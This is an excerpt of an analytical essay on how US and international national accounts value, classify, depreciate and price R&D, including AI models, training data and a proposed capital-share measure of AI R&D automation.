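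That reason for the boundary is practical rather than principled. If a company spends 100 on inventing a technique, the accounts record an asset, but they treat 100 spent on teaching the technique to its engineers as a current cost. Shifting money between the two would change measured investment even if both were equally useful.

Aspden's expert group also compromised on which research to count. Most of the group thought that, in principle, only research meant to increase future production should count, which would exclude the study of dead languages. But such work accounts for a very small share of R&D spending, and the group judged that separating it out would not be worthwhile and would probably make the figures less accurate.

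### Research that is given away

The most difficult dispute was over research that governments, universities and charities publish for anyone to use. Under the 1993 SNA, an asset needs an owner who enforces ownership rights and can gain economic benefits from holding or using it. A minority of Aspden's group argued that published research meets neither condition, because nobody in particular owns knowledge once everyone has it.

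The majority compared published research to roads. A government lets people drive on its roads for free, and statisticians still count the roads as assets it holds for the community. Research likewise helps the whole economy produce more. Sveikauskas objected that there was little evidence that government and nonprofit research raised the output of private firms. Aspden replied that this was the wrong test, because much public research is meant to improve health, the environment or defence.

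Some members of the minority proposed a simpler rule that would treat business research as investment and government and nonprofit research as consumption. The majority thought this too crude, because governments patent some of their results and keep much defence research secret, while businesses also receive public money for research. The effect would also have varied greatly between countries, since businesses carried out over 70 per cent of R&D in the United States and Japan, but only 47 per cent in Australia and 20 per cent in Mexico.

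The ISWGNA, the international working group that oversaw the update, agreed on a compromise in 2006 and recorded it in *Freely available Research and Development (R&D)*. In principle, research that brings its owner no economic benefit is not a fixed asset, and the 2008 SNA kept that principle. The strongest candidates for exclusion were basic research by universities, governments and nonprofits, which made up about 20 per cent of R&D spending on average in the countries with data.

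BEA has in effect sided with the majority, counting publicly funded research as an asset and the general public's benefits among the government's own. The comparison with roads supports this only in part. A government can close a road or charge a toll, but it can't take back a published theorem, so its ownership amounts to little more than having paid for it. Leaving out published research would be a serious omission if the aim is to record what helps a country to produce, since so much later research depends on it. But if an asset has to be something its owner controls, much of the federal R&D stock doesn't qualify. This objection is weak for research that a company pays for and keeps secret, because the company can both control the results and profit from them.

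## Valuing the R&D that a firm does for itself

Research that a company keeps secret has a clear owner but no price, because nobody outside the company buys it. Customers pay one price that covers the research, materials and labour that went into a product. Moylan and Okubo contrast research with computers, which have a market price that statisticians can use. The value of research is spread across everything the company sells. Statisticians also cannot use the price of something similar, because research projects differ too much from one another, as Crawford and colleagues point out.

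In principle, the research is worth the present value of the benefits it will bring its owner:

present value = B₁/(1 + i) + B₂/(1 + i)² + B₃/(1 + i)³ + …

Here B₁, B₂ and so on are the extra profits the owner expects in each future year, and i is the return the owner could earn elsewhere. If i is 10 per cent, research that will add 30 a year to profits for five years is worth 114, but only 76 if it will add 20 a year. A company could easily misjudge these extra profits by that much, and a statistician has even less information.

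BEA does use present values for films, books and music. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), another chapter of the agency's handbook, it values these works by the royalties and other revenue they should bring in, because it lacks adequate information on what most of them cost to make. By contrast, R&D costs have been surveyed for decades, but very little income can be traced to a particular project.

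Cost is an imperfect measure of what R&D is worth. A company normally funds a project only if it expects the results to be worth at least what they cost, so cost is closer to the value of the least promising project it funds than to the value of a typical one. A discovery that transforms the company also counts for no more than a modest improvement that cost the same. And if the company learns to do research for 60 that used to cost 100, the recorded value falls to 60, at least before any adjustment for prices. Automation that made research cheaper could therefore appear in the accounts as a fall in investment.

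### The sum of costs

The 2008 SNA gives the following formula for output that a business makes for its own use:

value = compensation of employees + intermediate inputs + depreciation of the assets used + net return on those assets + taxes on production less subsidies

Intermediate inputs here include chemicals, electricity, contractors' services and rented equipment. Depreciation and the net return together make up capital services, the cost of using buildings and equipment for a year. The last term covers taxes such as property tax on a laboratory, but not tax on profits. This term is usually small, and BEA lists no separate adjustment for it when describing how it estimates R&D.

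Statisticians leave out the net return when the producer is a government or a nonprofit organisation. They therefore record a higher value for a company laboratory's research than for the research of a public laboratory with identical staff and equipment.

The formula also shows how much of the value comes from outside the organisation that does the research. *Concepts, Data, and Methods* (Guci, Medeiros and van Duym, 2025), which explains an experimental satellite account for R&D production, gives BEA's newest figures. In 2023, American investment in R&D was $1,003.0 billion, while the value added in doing R&D was $701.8 billion. Intermediate inputs account for most of the difference, and trade in R&D for a smaller part. So up to 30 per cent of the recorded value of American R&D consists of goods and services that researchers' employers bought from other producers. The rest is employees'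 pay and the income from owned buildings and machines.

The source of these estimates matters for any industry with unusual R&D costs. BEA's detailed industry tables assume that research everywhere uses the same mix of inputs as the commercial R&D industry, so a company that spent most of its research budget on computing would appear in them with that industry's mix instead. Guci and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using survey data on R&D wherever they can, but they publish separate figures only for value added, compensation and employment.

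### Converting the survey figures

Surveys that follow the Frascati Manual count the full price of equipment as R&D spending in the year of purchase. National accountants have to subtract that price, because the accounts already record it as investment in equipment and the year's research used up only part of the equipment.

Suppose a company reports spending 1,000 on research it carried out. It owns laboratories and equipment worth 400, which lose 100 in value during the year. The money invested in them could have earned 5 per cent elsewhere. About an eighth of the research was for an outside customer.

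| | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs | 500 | 500 |
| Other current costs | 300 | 800 |
| Capital expenditure | 200 | 1,000 |
| Take out capital expenditure | −200 | 800 |
| Add depreciation of research assets | +100 | 900 |
| Add net return on them (5% of 400) | +20 | 920 |
| Add taxes less subsidies not already in the costs | +5 | 925 |
| Take out research done for a customer | −125 | 800 |

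The company's own-account R&D is worth 800. The R&D it sold counts as the customer's investment, valued at the 125 the customer paid. If the company had also bought research from someone else, that purchase would count as the company's investment too, but not as own-account R&D.

American business data need less conversion because the NCSES survey total already excludes equipment purchases and includes depreciation. BEA made both adjustments to the federal government's figures. For 2007, it started with $27.6 billion of research in the government's own laboratories, subtracted $1.1 billion for small equipment and added $1.6 billion for depreciation, which gave $28.1 billion.

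For private business, Crawford and colleagues set out how BEA originally got from survey costs to investment for 2007:

| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Survey costs of R&D that businesses carried out | 269.3 |
| Adjustment for a later change of survey | +9.2 |
| Replace companies' depreciation with BEA's measure | −0.1 |
| Take out software R&D, then part of software investment | −47.7 |
| Take out R&D that BEA counts as sold, at cost | −115.1 |
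| **Own-account R&D** | **115.6** |
| Add R&D from companies' own headquarters and separate laboratories | +64.6 |
| Add R&D bought from other businesses | +9.5 |
| Add imported R&D | +10.8 |
| Add other purchases, mainly from nonprofits and universities | +10.2 |
| **Investment in R&D by private business** | **210.8** |

The depreciation adjustment is tiny in total, but larger differences between industries partly cancel out. In drug manufacturing alone, it took $0.7 billion off.

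The $64.6 billion changes the meaning of "own-account". BEA's industry accounts classify each site separately, so when a drug company's laboratory passes its results to the same company's factory, BEA records the factory as buying research. In drug manufacturing, BEA moved $16.3 billion of such work from own-account to purchased R&D. By this definition, 55 per cent of business investment in R&D was own-account in 2007. If the term covers all research that a company did for itself, at any of its sites, the share was about 85 per cent in 2007 and 81 per cent in 2009.

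Survey results arrive late, so for the latest year BEA extrapolates from the R&D expenses in listed companies' annual reports and the receipts of the commercial R&D industry. For the first estimate of each quarter, it uses a "judgmental trend" (the handbook's term). The newest figures for a fast-growing industry therefore depend heavily on what companies choose to call R&D in their own accounts, and BEA adds up the costs in detail only later.

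### The change of 2018

Until 2018, BEA included depreciation in the cost of own-account research but not the net return, so the measured value of research depended on whether a company owned or rented its equipment. In the earlier example of two laboratories with the same chips, BEA would have valued the renter's research at 210 a year, because the rent included the supplier's profit, and the buyer's at 200. The buyer gave up what the 300 it spent on chips could have earned elsewhere, but BEA did not count that as a cost.

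BEA corrected this in its 2018 revision by replacing the depreciation that companies report in the R&D survey with its own estimate of capital services, and it did the same for software that companies write for themselves (Chute, McCulla and Smith, *Preview of the 2018 Comprehensive Update*, 2018). Chute and colleagues argue that this gives a fuller measure of the opportunity cost, what the company gives up by using its assets for research.

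Capital services are hard to observe. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) notes that they resemble hours of labour, but companies own most of the assets they use, so there is usually no rental payment to record. Statisticians instead estimate what the rent would have been. *Measuring R&D Capital Services and the Production Account*, a BEA document connected with the 2006 satellite account, gives the standard formula:

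cost of using an asset for a year = p × (r + d − g)

Here p is the price of a new asset, r the rate of return, d the rate of depreciation and g the expected rise in the price of new assets. A machine might cost 100, depreciate at 25 per cent a year and have to earn 8 per cent. If the price of new machines is rising by 2 per cent a year, a year's use costs 31. If the price is falling by 10 per cent, a year's use costs 43, because the machine loses more value over the year. The difference matters for computing equipment, whose price for a given performance has usually fallen.

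The formula needs a rate of return, for which BEA uses external rates from BLS. These come from outside the producer's accounts, for example from interest rates. The alternative is to find the rate that makes the cost of all the assets equal the industry's capital income, but that would be partly circular, because capital income already includes the value of own-account research. The choice of external rate also affects the value given to the research. The 2006 document estimated that business assets earned an average of 10.7 per cent a year after inflation between 1959 and 2002. At that rate, the net return in the first table would be 43 instead of 20, and the value of all the company's research would be 2.5 per cent higher.

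For the country as a whole, the change was small. BEA's *Improved Estimates of the National Income and Product Accounts* (2018) gives the effects on investment, and therefore on GDP:

| Billion dollars | 2012 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital services added to own-account R&D | 8.0 | 10.2 |
| Capital services added to own-account software | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Total increase in investment | 11.2 | 14.4 |

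Moylan and Okubo attribute all $14.4 billion to R&D, but $4.2 billion of it was software. The remaining $10.2 billion was about 2.4 per cent of private investment in R&D in 2017. The total for 2008 was only about $2 billion. Research equipment is very unlikely to have grown fast enough to explain the rise from 2008 to 2012, so BEA probably phased the change in.

Recording more investment raised national income by only $3.5 billion in 2017, because national income excludes depreciation. The added investment builds up a larger stock of assets each year, and by 2017 the extra depreciation on that stock equaled about three-quarters of the increase in GDP.

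In the same revision, BEA moved the development of software originals, from which companies make copies to sell, from software investment to R&D. This raised R&D investment for 2017 by $71.6 billion and lowered software investment by the same amount, so GDP did not change. The move raised the R&D figure seven times as much as capital services did. Anyone who compares R&D figures published before and after 2018 could mistake this for a surge in research.

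### Costs that research shares with other work

The formula works only if a company knows which costs belong to research. Many R&D employees also do other work, so companies have to estimate how much of their employees' time goes to research. The headcount and full-time equivalent figures in the 2023 survey imply that the average R&D employee spent about 92 per cent of a full-time job on research. If the true figure were 85 per cent, reported pay for R&D would be about 8 per cent too high and reported total R&D costs about 5 per cent too high.

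BEA's estimate for own-account software rests on a cruder assumption, that programmers and systems analysts spend about half their time on new or much improved software for their employer. BEA multiplies the number of these workers by their wages, halves the result, and then estimates their benefits and the intermediate inputs in proportion. If they actually spend 40 per cent of their time on such software, nearly the whole estimate, not just the wage portion, is too high by a quarter. AI coding agents could make the assumption less reliable by raising that share, if they take over routine maintenance, or by lowering it, if they do the new development.

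Overheads are harder to divide, because there may be no correct answer. Suppose a company spends 100 on a building, its security and a computer department. Its researchers are 30 per cent of the staff, occupy half the floor space and account for 80 per cent of the computer use. Research could reasonably bear 30, 50 or 80 of the cost, depending on which measure the company uses. The Frascati Manual calls for a fair share, companies choose the method, and BEA lists no adjustment for overheads. The survey's "all other costs" line, which probably includes many of these items, was 12.9 per cent of the total in 2023. If companies misallocated a third of it, the value of R&D would be wrong by about 4 per cent.

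Equipment raises the same difficulty. A company might use its chips to serve customers by day and to run experiments by night. If a year's use costs 100 and the hours divide evenly, 50 would count as research. But if the company would have bought all the chips for its customers anyway, the experiments add little more than the cost of electricity. By the same reasoning, if the researchers would have needed all the chips even without customers, serving customers adds almost nothing. Economists call this a joint cost. Better records of who used the chips would show how many hours went to each use, but someone would still have to decide how to split the cost.

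BEA estimates capital services from its own data on prices, depreciation and capital stocks, which can't show how a particular company divides its machines' time between research and other uses. This matters little in the national total because depreciation was only 3.7 per cent of business R&D costs in 2023, so doubling it would raise the total by less than 4 per cent. But where owned computing makes up half the cost of research, halving the share of chip costs assigned to research would cut the recorded value of the research by a quarter.

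Stock-based pay is easier to assign to research than to value. Leaving it out would reduce employees' share of US business R&D costs in 2023 from 65 to 61 per cent. Under American accounting rules, companies generally value a share award on the day they grant it and spread that cost over the years the employee must stay to receive the shares. If shares worth 100 when granted are worth 300 when the employee receives them, the company still reports a cost of 100.

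There is a good case for using the lower figure, because it is closer to what the company thought it was offering for the work, and the later gain came from the stock market. But an employee who could leave for a rival will compare the rival's offer with the 300. For American business as a whole, valuing all stock pay at three times its reported cost would add about 23 per cent to the cost of R&D. That is an extreme case, but it is plausible for a young company whose share price is soaring, and the error would be much larger than the errors from overheads or staff time.

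### Research bought, sold and moved within a group

BEA adds a profit markup to research that businesses sell, but not to research they do for themselves (own-account research). So if a company stops buying research from an outside laboratory and hires the laboratory's staff to continue the same experiments, its measured investment will usually fall.

The 2018 change narrowed this gap but did not close it. Suppose research costs 100, including depreciation, and an outside laboratory sells it for 112. If the net return on the equipment is 2, the accounts value the same research at 102 when a company does it for itself. The other 10 in the laboratory's price might pay its owners for risk or for their own earlier discoveries, or result from weak competition.

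Adding a markup to own-account research as well would make its value depend less on how companies organise their work. However, no customer has judged the research to be worth more than it cost, and a company may do it internally because outside laboratories charge too much. A 10 per cent markup on all the research that American companies did for themselves in 2007, including transfers from their own laboratories, would have raised business investment in R&D by $18 billion, or 8.5 per cent.

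To divide research between own-account and sold, BEA also needs to know who paid for it. For most years, the survey did not show this for companies whose main business is R&D, so BEA assumed that they did half their research for themselves. It based this on the surveys for 2008 and 2009, when the share was about 50 per cent. Such companies are a small part of the total. If the true share in 2007 had been 60 per cent, their own-account research would have been $1.1 billion higher, or about half a per cent of all business investment in R&D.

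When one part of a corporate group sells research to another, the group may have set the price itself. BEA avoids this problem within the United States by valuing transfers between a company's laboratories and factories at cost, but research that crosses a border enters the accounts at the price in the trade statistics. A group can lower its taxes by having a subsidiary in a low-tax country charge a high price for research or pay a low one. Tax authorities require the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, but nobody knows that price for unique research.

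Imports made up $10.8 billion of business investment in R&D in 2007. Even if all of these imports had come from related companies at prices 50 per cent too high or too low, the total would have been off by roughly 2 to 5 per cent. The error for a single multinational could be far larger.

### Research that uses earlier research

Researchers use earlier research as well as buildings and machines. Moylan and Okubo describe applied research as drawing on basic research, and development as drawing on both applied research and earlier development. If R&D is a fixed asset, then a company that uses last year's discovery to make this year's is using capital services, just as it does when it uses a microscope. When research is valued by the sum of its costs, the value of the new research should include those services.

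Licensing strengthens the argument. If a company pays another firm 10 to use a patented technique in its experiments, the fee counts as a cost of its research. If it invented the technique itself, it pays no fee, and the same experiments are valued at 10 less in the accounts. BEA changed its treatment of equipment in 2018 to correct much the same inconsistency.

The difficulty is that each research asset would then contain part of the value of the ones before it. Suppose a company spends 100 a year on people, materials and equipment for research. Its stock of past research depreciates at 20 per cent a year and earns a return of 15 per cent after inflation, which is the rate that BEA assumed for R&D in 2006. If research prices move in line with general inflation, using the stock for a year costs 35 per cent of its value. Let s be the share of these services that goes into new research. Once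 the stock has settled at a constant size, it equals five times each year's research, V, so

V = 100 + s × 0.35 × 5V, or V = 100 / (1 − 1.75s)

If a tenth of the services goes into new research, each year's research is worth 121. It is worth 154 if the share is a fifth and 333 if it is two-fifths, and the value grows without limit as the share approaches four-sevenths. The laboratory spends 100 a year in every case. The result depends almost entirely on the share, s, which nobody observes.

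It isn't even clear that s has a definite value. A microscope in the research department can't inspect products in the factory at the same time, so its hours can be split between research and production. But a company can use a chemical process in every factory and every experiment at once. Dividing the value of the process between products and new research is another joint-cost problem, and a much larger one than the problem with the chips.

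BEA appears to leave these services out. Its handbook refers to the "structures and equipment used to produce R&D". Companies' own figures don't supply the missing value, since companies generally write off their research at once and so report no depreciation on it. The size of the 2018 change also suggests that BEA omits these services. Private investment in R&D was $422 billion in 2017, and the assets built up by spending on that scale must provide services worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If BEA had counted even a tenth of them in the cost of new research, the revision would have been tens of billions of dollars, not $10.2 billion.

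For national totals, leaving them out is more sensible than adding a very large number based on a guess. But the omission has a particular effect on AI companies, because an AI model is the result of past research and can also do part of the next project. Suppose a company pays a rival 40 to use a coding model for its research. Of this, 25 covers the cost of running the model and 15 goes towards the rival's research costs and profit. If the company then switches to an equally good model of its own that costs the same to run, the recorded cost of the work falls from 40 to 25, because the accounts include the chips and electricity but nothing for the research that created the model.

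## How R&D assets are classified, priced and written off

Once statisticians have valued a piece of research, they decide what kind of asset it is, how fast it loses value, and how much of any rise in spending comes from higher prices. These decisions affect how much research a country appears to own and how quickly its research appears to grow.

### Research or software?

Much R&D consists of writing software, which BEA has counted as investment since 1999. In 2003 it added software originals, the master versions of programs that a company sells. By 2013, BEA was therefore already counting a company's work on a new database program as software investment, and the company was also reporting the same programmers' pay in the R&D survey.

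To avoid counting that work twice, BEA subtracted software research from its R&D figures for 1990 onwards. The survey-based estimates for earlier years had already left it out. The subtraction kept originals classified as software, although BEA recognised that developing them fits its own definition of R&D, as Chute and colleagues explain. In 2018 BEA moved originals into R&D, with revisions back to 1987, which made the subtraction unnecessary. Software that a company writes only for its own use, such as a payroll system, remained classified as software.

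Classifying an AI model as R&D or as software can change its recorded value. BEA values R&D using companies' reported costs, but it estimates the value of own-account software by scaling up programmers' pay, mainly using ratios from the Census Bureau's economic census. Suppose a company pays developers 100 and rents computing for 300 to train a model, while software producers typically spend 50 on inputs for every 100 of pay. Leaving smaller items aside, the model would be recorded at 400 as R&D but only 150 as software, because the typical ratio of inputs to pay is too low for a model made mainly with rented computing.

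Classification also differs between countries. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft on measuring AI in the national accounts, point out that software spending in the course of R&D counts as R&D in the United States but as software in Europe. Two identical laboratories, one in the United States and one in Europe, could therefore appear to do very different amounts of R&D. Partly because of this difference, the paper's international comparison excludes the information and communication industry.

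### Where a trained model belongs

People write the program that trains a model, but the model itself consists largely of weights, the numbers that the program adjusts as it works through data. BEA made its 2018 rule for programs that a company copies and sells. An AI company usually runs the copies itself and sells access to them, which is similar enough that R&D is a reasonable category. A model used only inside the company, to help staff write code, is more like a payroll system and would be own-account software. But a company can also sell access to the same model that its staff use.

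The new international standard, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), puts AI under software. The UN's Economic and Social Council adopted a resolution on it in June 2025. The draft of its chapter on the digital economy, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, treats an AI system as a special type of software because software controls it, even if the system also includes data and hardware. The draft encourages countries to publish AI as an "of which" item, a separate figure within the software total. A robot with built-in AI is still classified as equipment. Consultation on the draft led to only small changes in these paragraphs, including a few words on generative AI. The OECD's table of the new asset classes keeps R&D separate and lists AI systems under "Computer software, data and databases".

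The same model could therefore count as R&D in the American accounts and as software under the international standard. R&D and software are both investment, so GDP would be the same if both methods recorded the same costs. But the R&D total would differ, and statisticians would apply a different depreciation rate and price index to the model.

Splitting the cost between R&D and software would make more sense than assigning it all to one category. The experiments are R&D because they produce knowledge that a laboratory can reuse in later models, while the final training run mostly produces a particular piece of software. But companies would have to report the two costs separately, and the final run is as hard to classify in the national accounts as in the R&D surveys.

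Bontadini and colleagues don't choose between the labels either. They treat AI as a combination of software, data and computing, and fit spending on it into existing categories:

| Spending | Treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing AI software, training models and doing AI research | Investment in own-account software, data or R&D |
| Chips and networking equipment | Investment in equipment by whoever buys them |
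| Cloud computing and AI services used to build something lasting, such as a company's own model | Should be part of the cost of that asset |
| AI services used up in day-to-day production | A current cost, although it resembles rent for another company's asset |
| Reorganising work and developing skills so that a firm can use AI | Mostly outside investment |

The American estimates combine research on software and AI with software itself, so the boundary between the two no longer matters. The combined figure works for measuring software's importance to the economy, but it doesn't show how much of the spending was research.

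The OECD and the European Commission estimate AI investment by multiplying existing figures for investment and related spending by AI's estimated share, which they base on patents and education statistics. They do not look for AI investment in company records. The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* puts the total for the European Union in 2023 at about €257 billion, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. R&D makes up 13 per cent of that and skills 41 per cent. The method can show roughly how much a country spends on AI, but patents and education statistics are little help in estimating what a particular model cost.

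### Training data

The 2025 standard also recognises data as an asset. The data must be digital, bring their owner an economic benefit and be useful in production for more than a year. Information generated as a by-product of other work doesn't count if nobody benefits from it. Most organisations produce their own data, so statisticians value the data at the cost of production, which includes planning what to collect, getting access to it and recording it.

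Under the United Nations draft, statisticians should value training data separately from AI software because the data may have other uses. For example, a cleaned text archive that a company uses for every new model would be a separate asset. Statisticians may include data in the software's cost only if the company assembled the data solely for that software and can't reuse them. This would apply to examples written to correct one model's faults.

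This creates another risk of double counting. Suppose a company spends 20 on a dataset that will last four years and 80 on everything else needed for its first model. If it reports all 100 as the cost of the model, and statisticians add 20 for the dataset, investment comes to 120. In principle, the model's cost should include only the first year's use of the data. That is 5, ignoring any return on the money tied up, so the model is worth 85 and total investment is 105. The 5 is still counted twice, but gross measures always contain this kind of overlap, as with the press and the cars.

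BEA's *Research Spotlight* of May 2026 describes experimental estimates of investment, prices, depreciation and stocks for data that organisations produce for themselves, with adjustments for multiple counting. The estimates exclude data analysis because it uses data rather than produces them.

Cost may be an even worse guide to the value of data than to the value of research. Bontadini and colleagues point out that a dataset of little use in 2018 might be very valuable in 2025 because newer models can learn more from it. It could also become nearly worthless if competitors found a way to generate similar data artificially, but its recorded cost would be the same in either case.

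### How research loses value

As competitors catch up and better methods appear, statisticians keep track of how much value research still has with the perpetual inventory method:

Kₜ = (1 − δ) × Kₜ₋₁ + Iₜ

Here K is the stock of research at the end of a year, I is the year's investment and δ is the depreciation rate. All amounts are in constant prices. The choice of δ makes a large difference:

| Depreciation rate | Value left from 100 after five years | Stock if a company invests 100 every year |
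|---|---|---|
| 15% | 44 | 667 |
| 25% | 24 | 400 |
| 40% | 8 | 250 |

Economists traditionally assumed that R&D depreciates by 15 per cent a year, and BEA used that rate for all R&D in the main version of its 2006 satellite account. In other versions it used the depreciation rates for equipment and software. None of these rates came from evidence about how long research stays useful. Such evidence is hard to get because companies rarely sell their research, so there are few second-hand prices.

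Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, worked from profits instead. In their model, a company decides how much research to do by looking ahead to the profit it will bring, and research depreciates as its contribution to profit declines. A simplified version shows how spending can reveal the rate. Suppose one more dollar of research adds *a* dollars to next year's profit, and that this contribution then shrinks by δ a year. If the company could earn a return of i elsewhere, the research is worth

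a / (i + δ)

The company keeps adding research until the last dollar it spends brings in future profits worth exactly a dollar today. At that point δ = a − i, where δ is the share of its value the research loses each year, a is what the last dollar adds to next year's profit, and i is the return the company could earn elsewhere. If the last dollar adds 35 cents and the company could earn 10 per cent elsewhere, the research must be losing 25 per cent of its value a year. If it lost value more slowly, the company would have done more research.

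Li and Hall used data from company accounts, BEA and the NSF for 1987 to 2008 to estimate depreciation rates for R&D in the main US high-technology industries. The rates varied between industries but were generally above 15 per cent. These estimates are a better basis than a single assumed rate, but they depend on companies judging their research correctly. In the simplified version of their model, overspending would lower the return on the last dollar, and the estimated depreciation rate would be too low as a result. The data also end well before companies began to train large language models.

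### A model that lasts less than a year

An industry's depreciation rate is an average over many kinds of research, and AI models may have unusually short lives. Bontadini and colleagues' price data include 21 releases of leading models by five developers in three years. If a company withdraws a model after nine months, the model doesn't meet the requirement that an asset be used in production for more than a year. Strictly, its cost would then be a current expense, and GDP would be lower by that amount.

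That would go too far if the company carried its training methods, code and data over to the next model. That knowledge would outlast the weights, even though the company paid for both together. Data pose a similar problem. Under the UN draft, when statisticians can't separate the cost of short-lived data from the cost of longer-lived data, they may count the whole cost as investment and assume a short average life. This overstates value added somewhat but keeps the longer-lived data in the accounts.

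The same draft suggests a longer life for AI programs, on the grounds that a program that learns from experience may improve with use at no extra cost. This seems plausible for a fraud detector that keeps learning from new transactions, but it poorly describes a language model whose weights stay fixed after release and which may lose most of its customers when a better one appears.

The assumed life matters most for a company whose spending is growing quickly. Suppose a company doubles its investment every year, from 25 two years ago to 50 last year and 100 this year. At a depreciation rate of 20 per cent, beginning the year after each investment, this year's charge is only 17, so net investment appears to be 83. If everything the company made this year was obsolete by December, the charge should be 100 and net investment zero. GDP is the same either way as long as the spending still counts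 as investment, but the 20 per cent rate makes net domestic product 83 too high. If spending were constant at 100 a year, the annual charge would eventually be 100 under both assumptions, but the stock would be 500 at the 20 per cent rate and zero if each year's work were obsolete by December.

### Measuring prices by costs

Spending can rise because a company does more research or because research becomes more expensive. To separate the two, statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator. For cars, they can compare the prices of similar models from one year to the next. Research has no such prices, so they usually use an index of input costs instead, such as researchers' pay and the cost of materials.

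Deflating R&D spending by an index of input prices leaves out gains in productivity. Suppose ten researchers cost 100 and find five useful improvements. The next year their pay rises by 5 per cent and, with better tools, they find ten. Spending and the index have both risen by 5 per cent, so measured research is unchanged even though the researchers found twice as many improvements.

BEA has tried to correct for this. BEA's *Innovation Account*, a page of background material, lists a 2012 study of R&D prices that takes an "input-cost approach with R&D productivity adjustment". Under this approach, if input costs rise by 3 per cent and productivity by 1 per cent, the price of research rises by about 2 per cent. Productivity growth is hard to estimate because cost records contain no separate measure of output. The estimate has to come from other evidence, and a general productivity trend would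 miss a sudden improvement in one field.

Software has a milder form of the same problem. As Chute and colleagues describe, BEA's price index for custom and own-account software combines the market price of packaged software with an index of programmers' pay and other costs. The packaged-software price already reflects productivity gains, but the cost index did not, so in 2018 BEA introduced an adjustment for the years from 1997 onward.

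AI services do have market prices, which Bontadini and colleagues used to build an experimental index. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. The price of a leading model, averaged across input and output, fell from $45 per million tokens in March 2023 to $21 in March 2026. The fitted trend was a fall of 24.5 per cent a year, but expensive new models kept appearing, so the data are also consistent with no fall. The draft also adjusts for quality using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests of AI systems. The adjusted price fell by 38.5 per cent a year.

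The direction of the adjustment is convincing, but its size is not. The capabilities index has no natural zero, so dividing a price by it gives an arbitrary answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, a difference of 15 per cent. Subtracting 100 from every score would leave the gap in points unchanged but raise the difference to 67 per cent. The draft's adjustment from $21 to about $8 is also puzzling, because by the growth rates it gives, the index rose by roughly a third over the three years, which would bring $21 down only to about $16.

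Price indexes and depreciation rates also have to be consistent with each other. If a new model as good as last year's costs 38.5 per cent less to use, the old model has lost value even if it has not changed. Statisticians can record that loss as a fall in the price of models or as depreciation through obsolescence. If they combine a rapidly falling price index with a depreciation rate that already includes the same obsolescence, they count the loss twice.

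### How fast research effort grows

A price index for inputs is the right tool when the aim is to measure research effort, and productivity is a separate matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, need such a measure to study whether AI could speed up its own development. They combine the work of human researchers, the computing used for experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers into a single quantity, real R&D effort. Its growth is the average growth of the inputs, weighted by their shares of spending:

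growth of effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of input)

The weights are based on the assumption that companies try to get the most research for their money, and so adjust their spending until another dollar brings the same gain whether it goes on people or on chips. If doubling every input also doubles research effort, each input's weight equals its share of spending. A 1 per cent increase in an input that takes 70 per cent of the budget then raises effort by 0.7 per cent.

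Total spending is price times quantity, added up over the inputs, so its growth divides into a price part and a quantity part. This gives a second way to calculate the same thing:

growth of effort = growth of spending − sum of (share of spending × growth of input price)

Suppose a company's R&D spending rises by 50 per cent in a year, with these changes in prices:

| | Share of spending | Change in price | Effect on the index |
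|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 30% | +10% | +3 points |
| Computing | 70% | −30% | −21 points |
| All inputs | 100% | | −18% |

Real effort therefore grows by about 68 per cent (50 + 18). A deflator based only on pay would have given 40 per cent.

The addition is exact only for continuous growth rates, and the changes here are large enough to make the error noticeable. With compounding and constant shares, input prices fall by 20 per cent and real effort rises by 87 per cent. The result also depends on the computing price used. If Bontadini and colleagues' rates of decline replace the 30 per cent, the simple calculation gives a rise in real effort of 64 per cent with token prices and 74 per cent with quality-adjusted token prices. Neither price series is ideal, because both track what customers pay for finished AI services, while much of a laboratory's computing is used for experiments.

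The weights may also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues note that if companies don't minimise their costs, the shares show only what the companies believe each input contributes. If a company can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price, another dollar spent on chips would bring it more research than another dollar spent on salaries, so computing's share of spending would understate its importance.

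The formula measures inference by the amount of computing used, so an AI agent's becoming twice as good at research on the same chips does not raise measured effort. Cunningham and colleagues put that improvement in a different part of their model, the response of research effort to AI capability. Using a quality-adjusted price for inference would move some of the improvement into the growth of inputs, which risks counting it twice.

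These choices affect estimates of the returns to research, which help to determine whether automated research would accelerate. When progress is steady, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given standard. They take it to be tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of 110 per cent. Because they lack the spending shares, they assume that research effort also triples every year, which gives returns of 1.

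If effort instead grew as in the example, at a continuous rate of 63 per cent, the returns would be about 1.8. Using the 41 per cent growth in spending, uncorrected for prices, would give 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing deflator suits AI R&D, because computing prices fall quickly while wages don't. They ask companies to publish their total R&D spending along with their own price index. They also found no data on what share of that spending goes to inference for research.

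## The proposed measure: capital's share of AI R&D spending

A company could calculate the capital share of its AI R&D spending without a new price index or depreciation rate. The share is the thirteenth of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose, and the formula needs only two totals:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

Total AI R&D spending covers labour, computing and everything else. As AI systems take over researchers' work, companies should spend more on computing relative to pay, so capital's share should rise. The share can also rise for other reasons, such as larger training runs.

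Chan and colleagues rate this metric's feasibility as high because companies already keep the necessary records. They describe separating computing from labour costs as "straightforward accounting" and suggest that tax definitions of R&D could make companies' figures comparable. That would work best for companies in the same country, because tax rules on R&D vary. They rate the metric's sensitivity as moderate, since it would reveal how a company divides its budget but not its techniques or what its models can do.

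The paper's formula includes costs other than capital and labour in total spending. In a blog post about the paper, Chan and colleagues describe the metric slightly differently, as the share of spending that goes to "capital compared to labour", which seems to leave those other costs out.

### Companion measures and confidential reporting

No single metric tracks automation perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading several together. Two others draw on the same kind of company records as the capital share:

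| Metric | What a company would report | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing as a percentage of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
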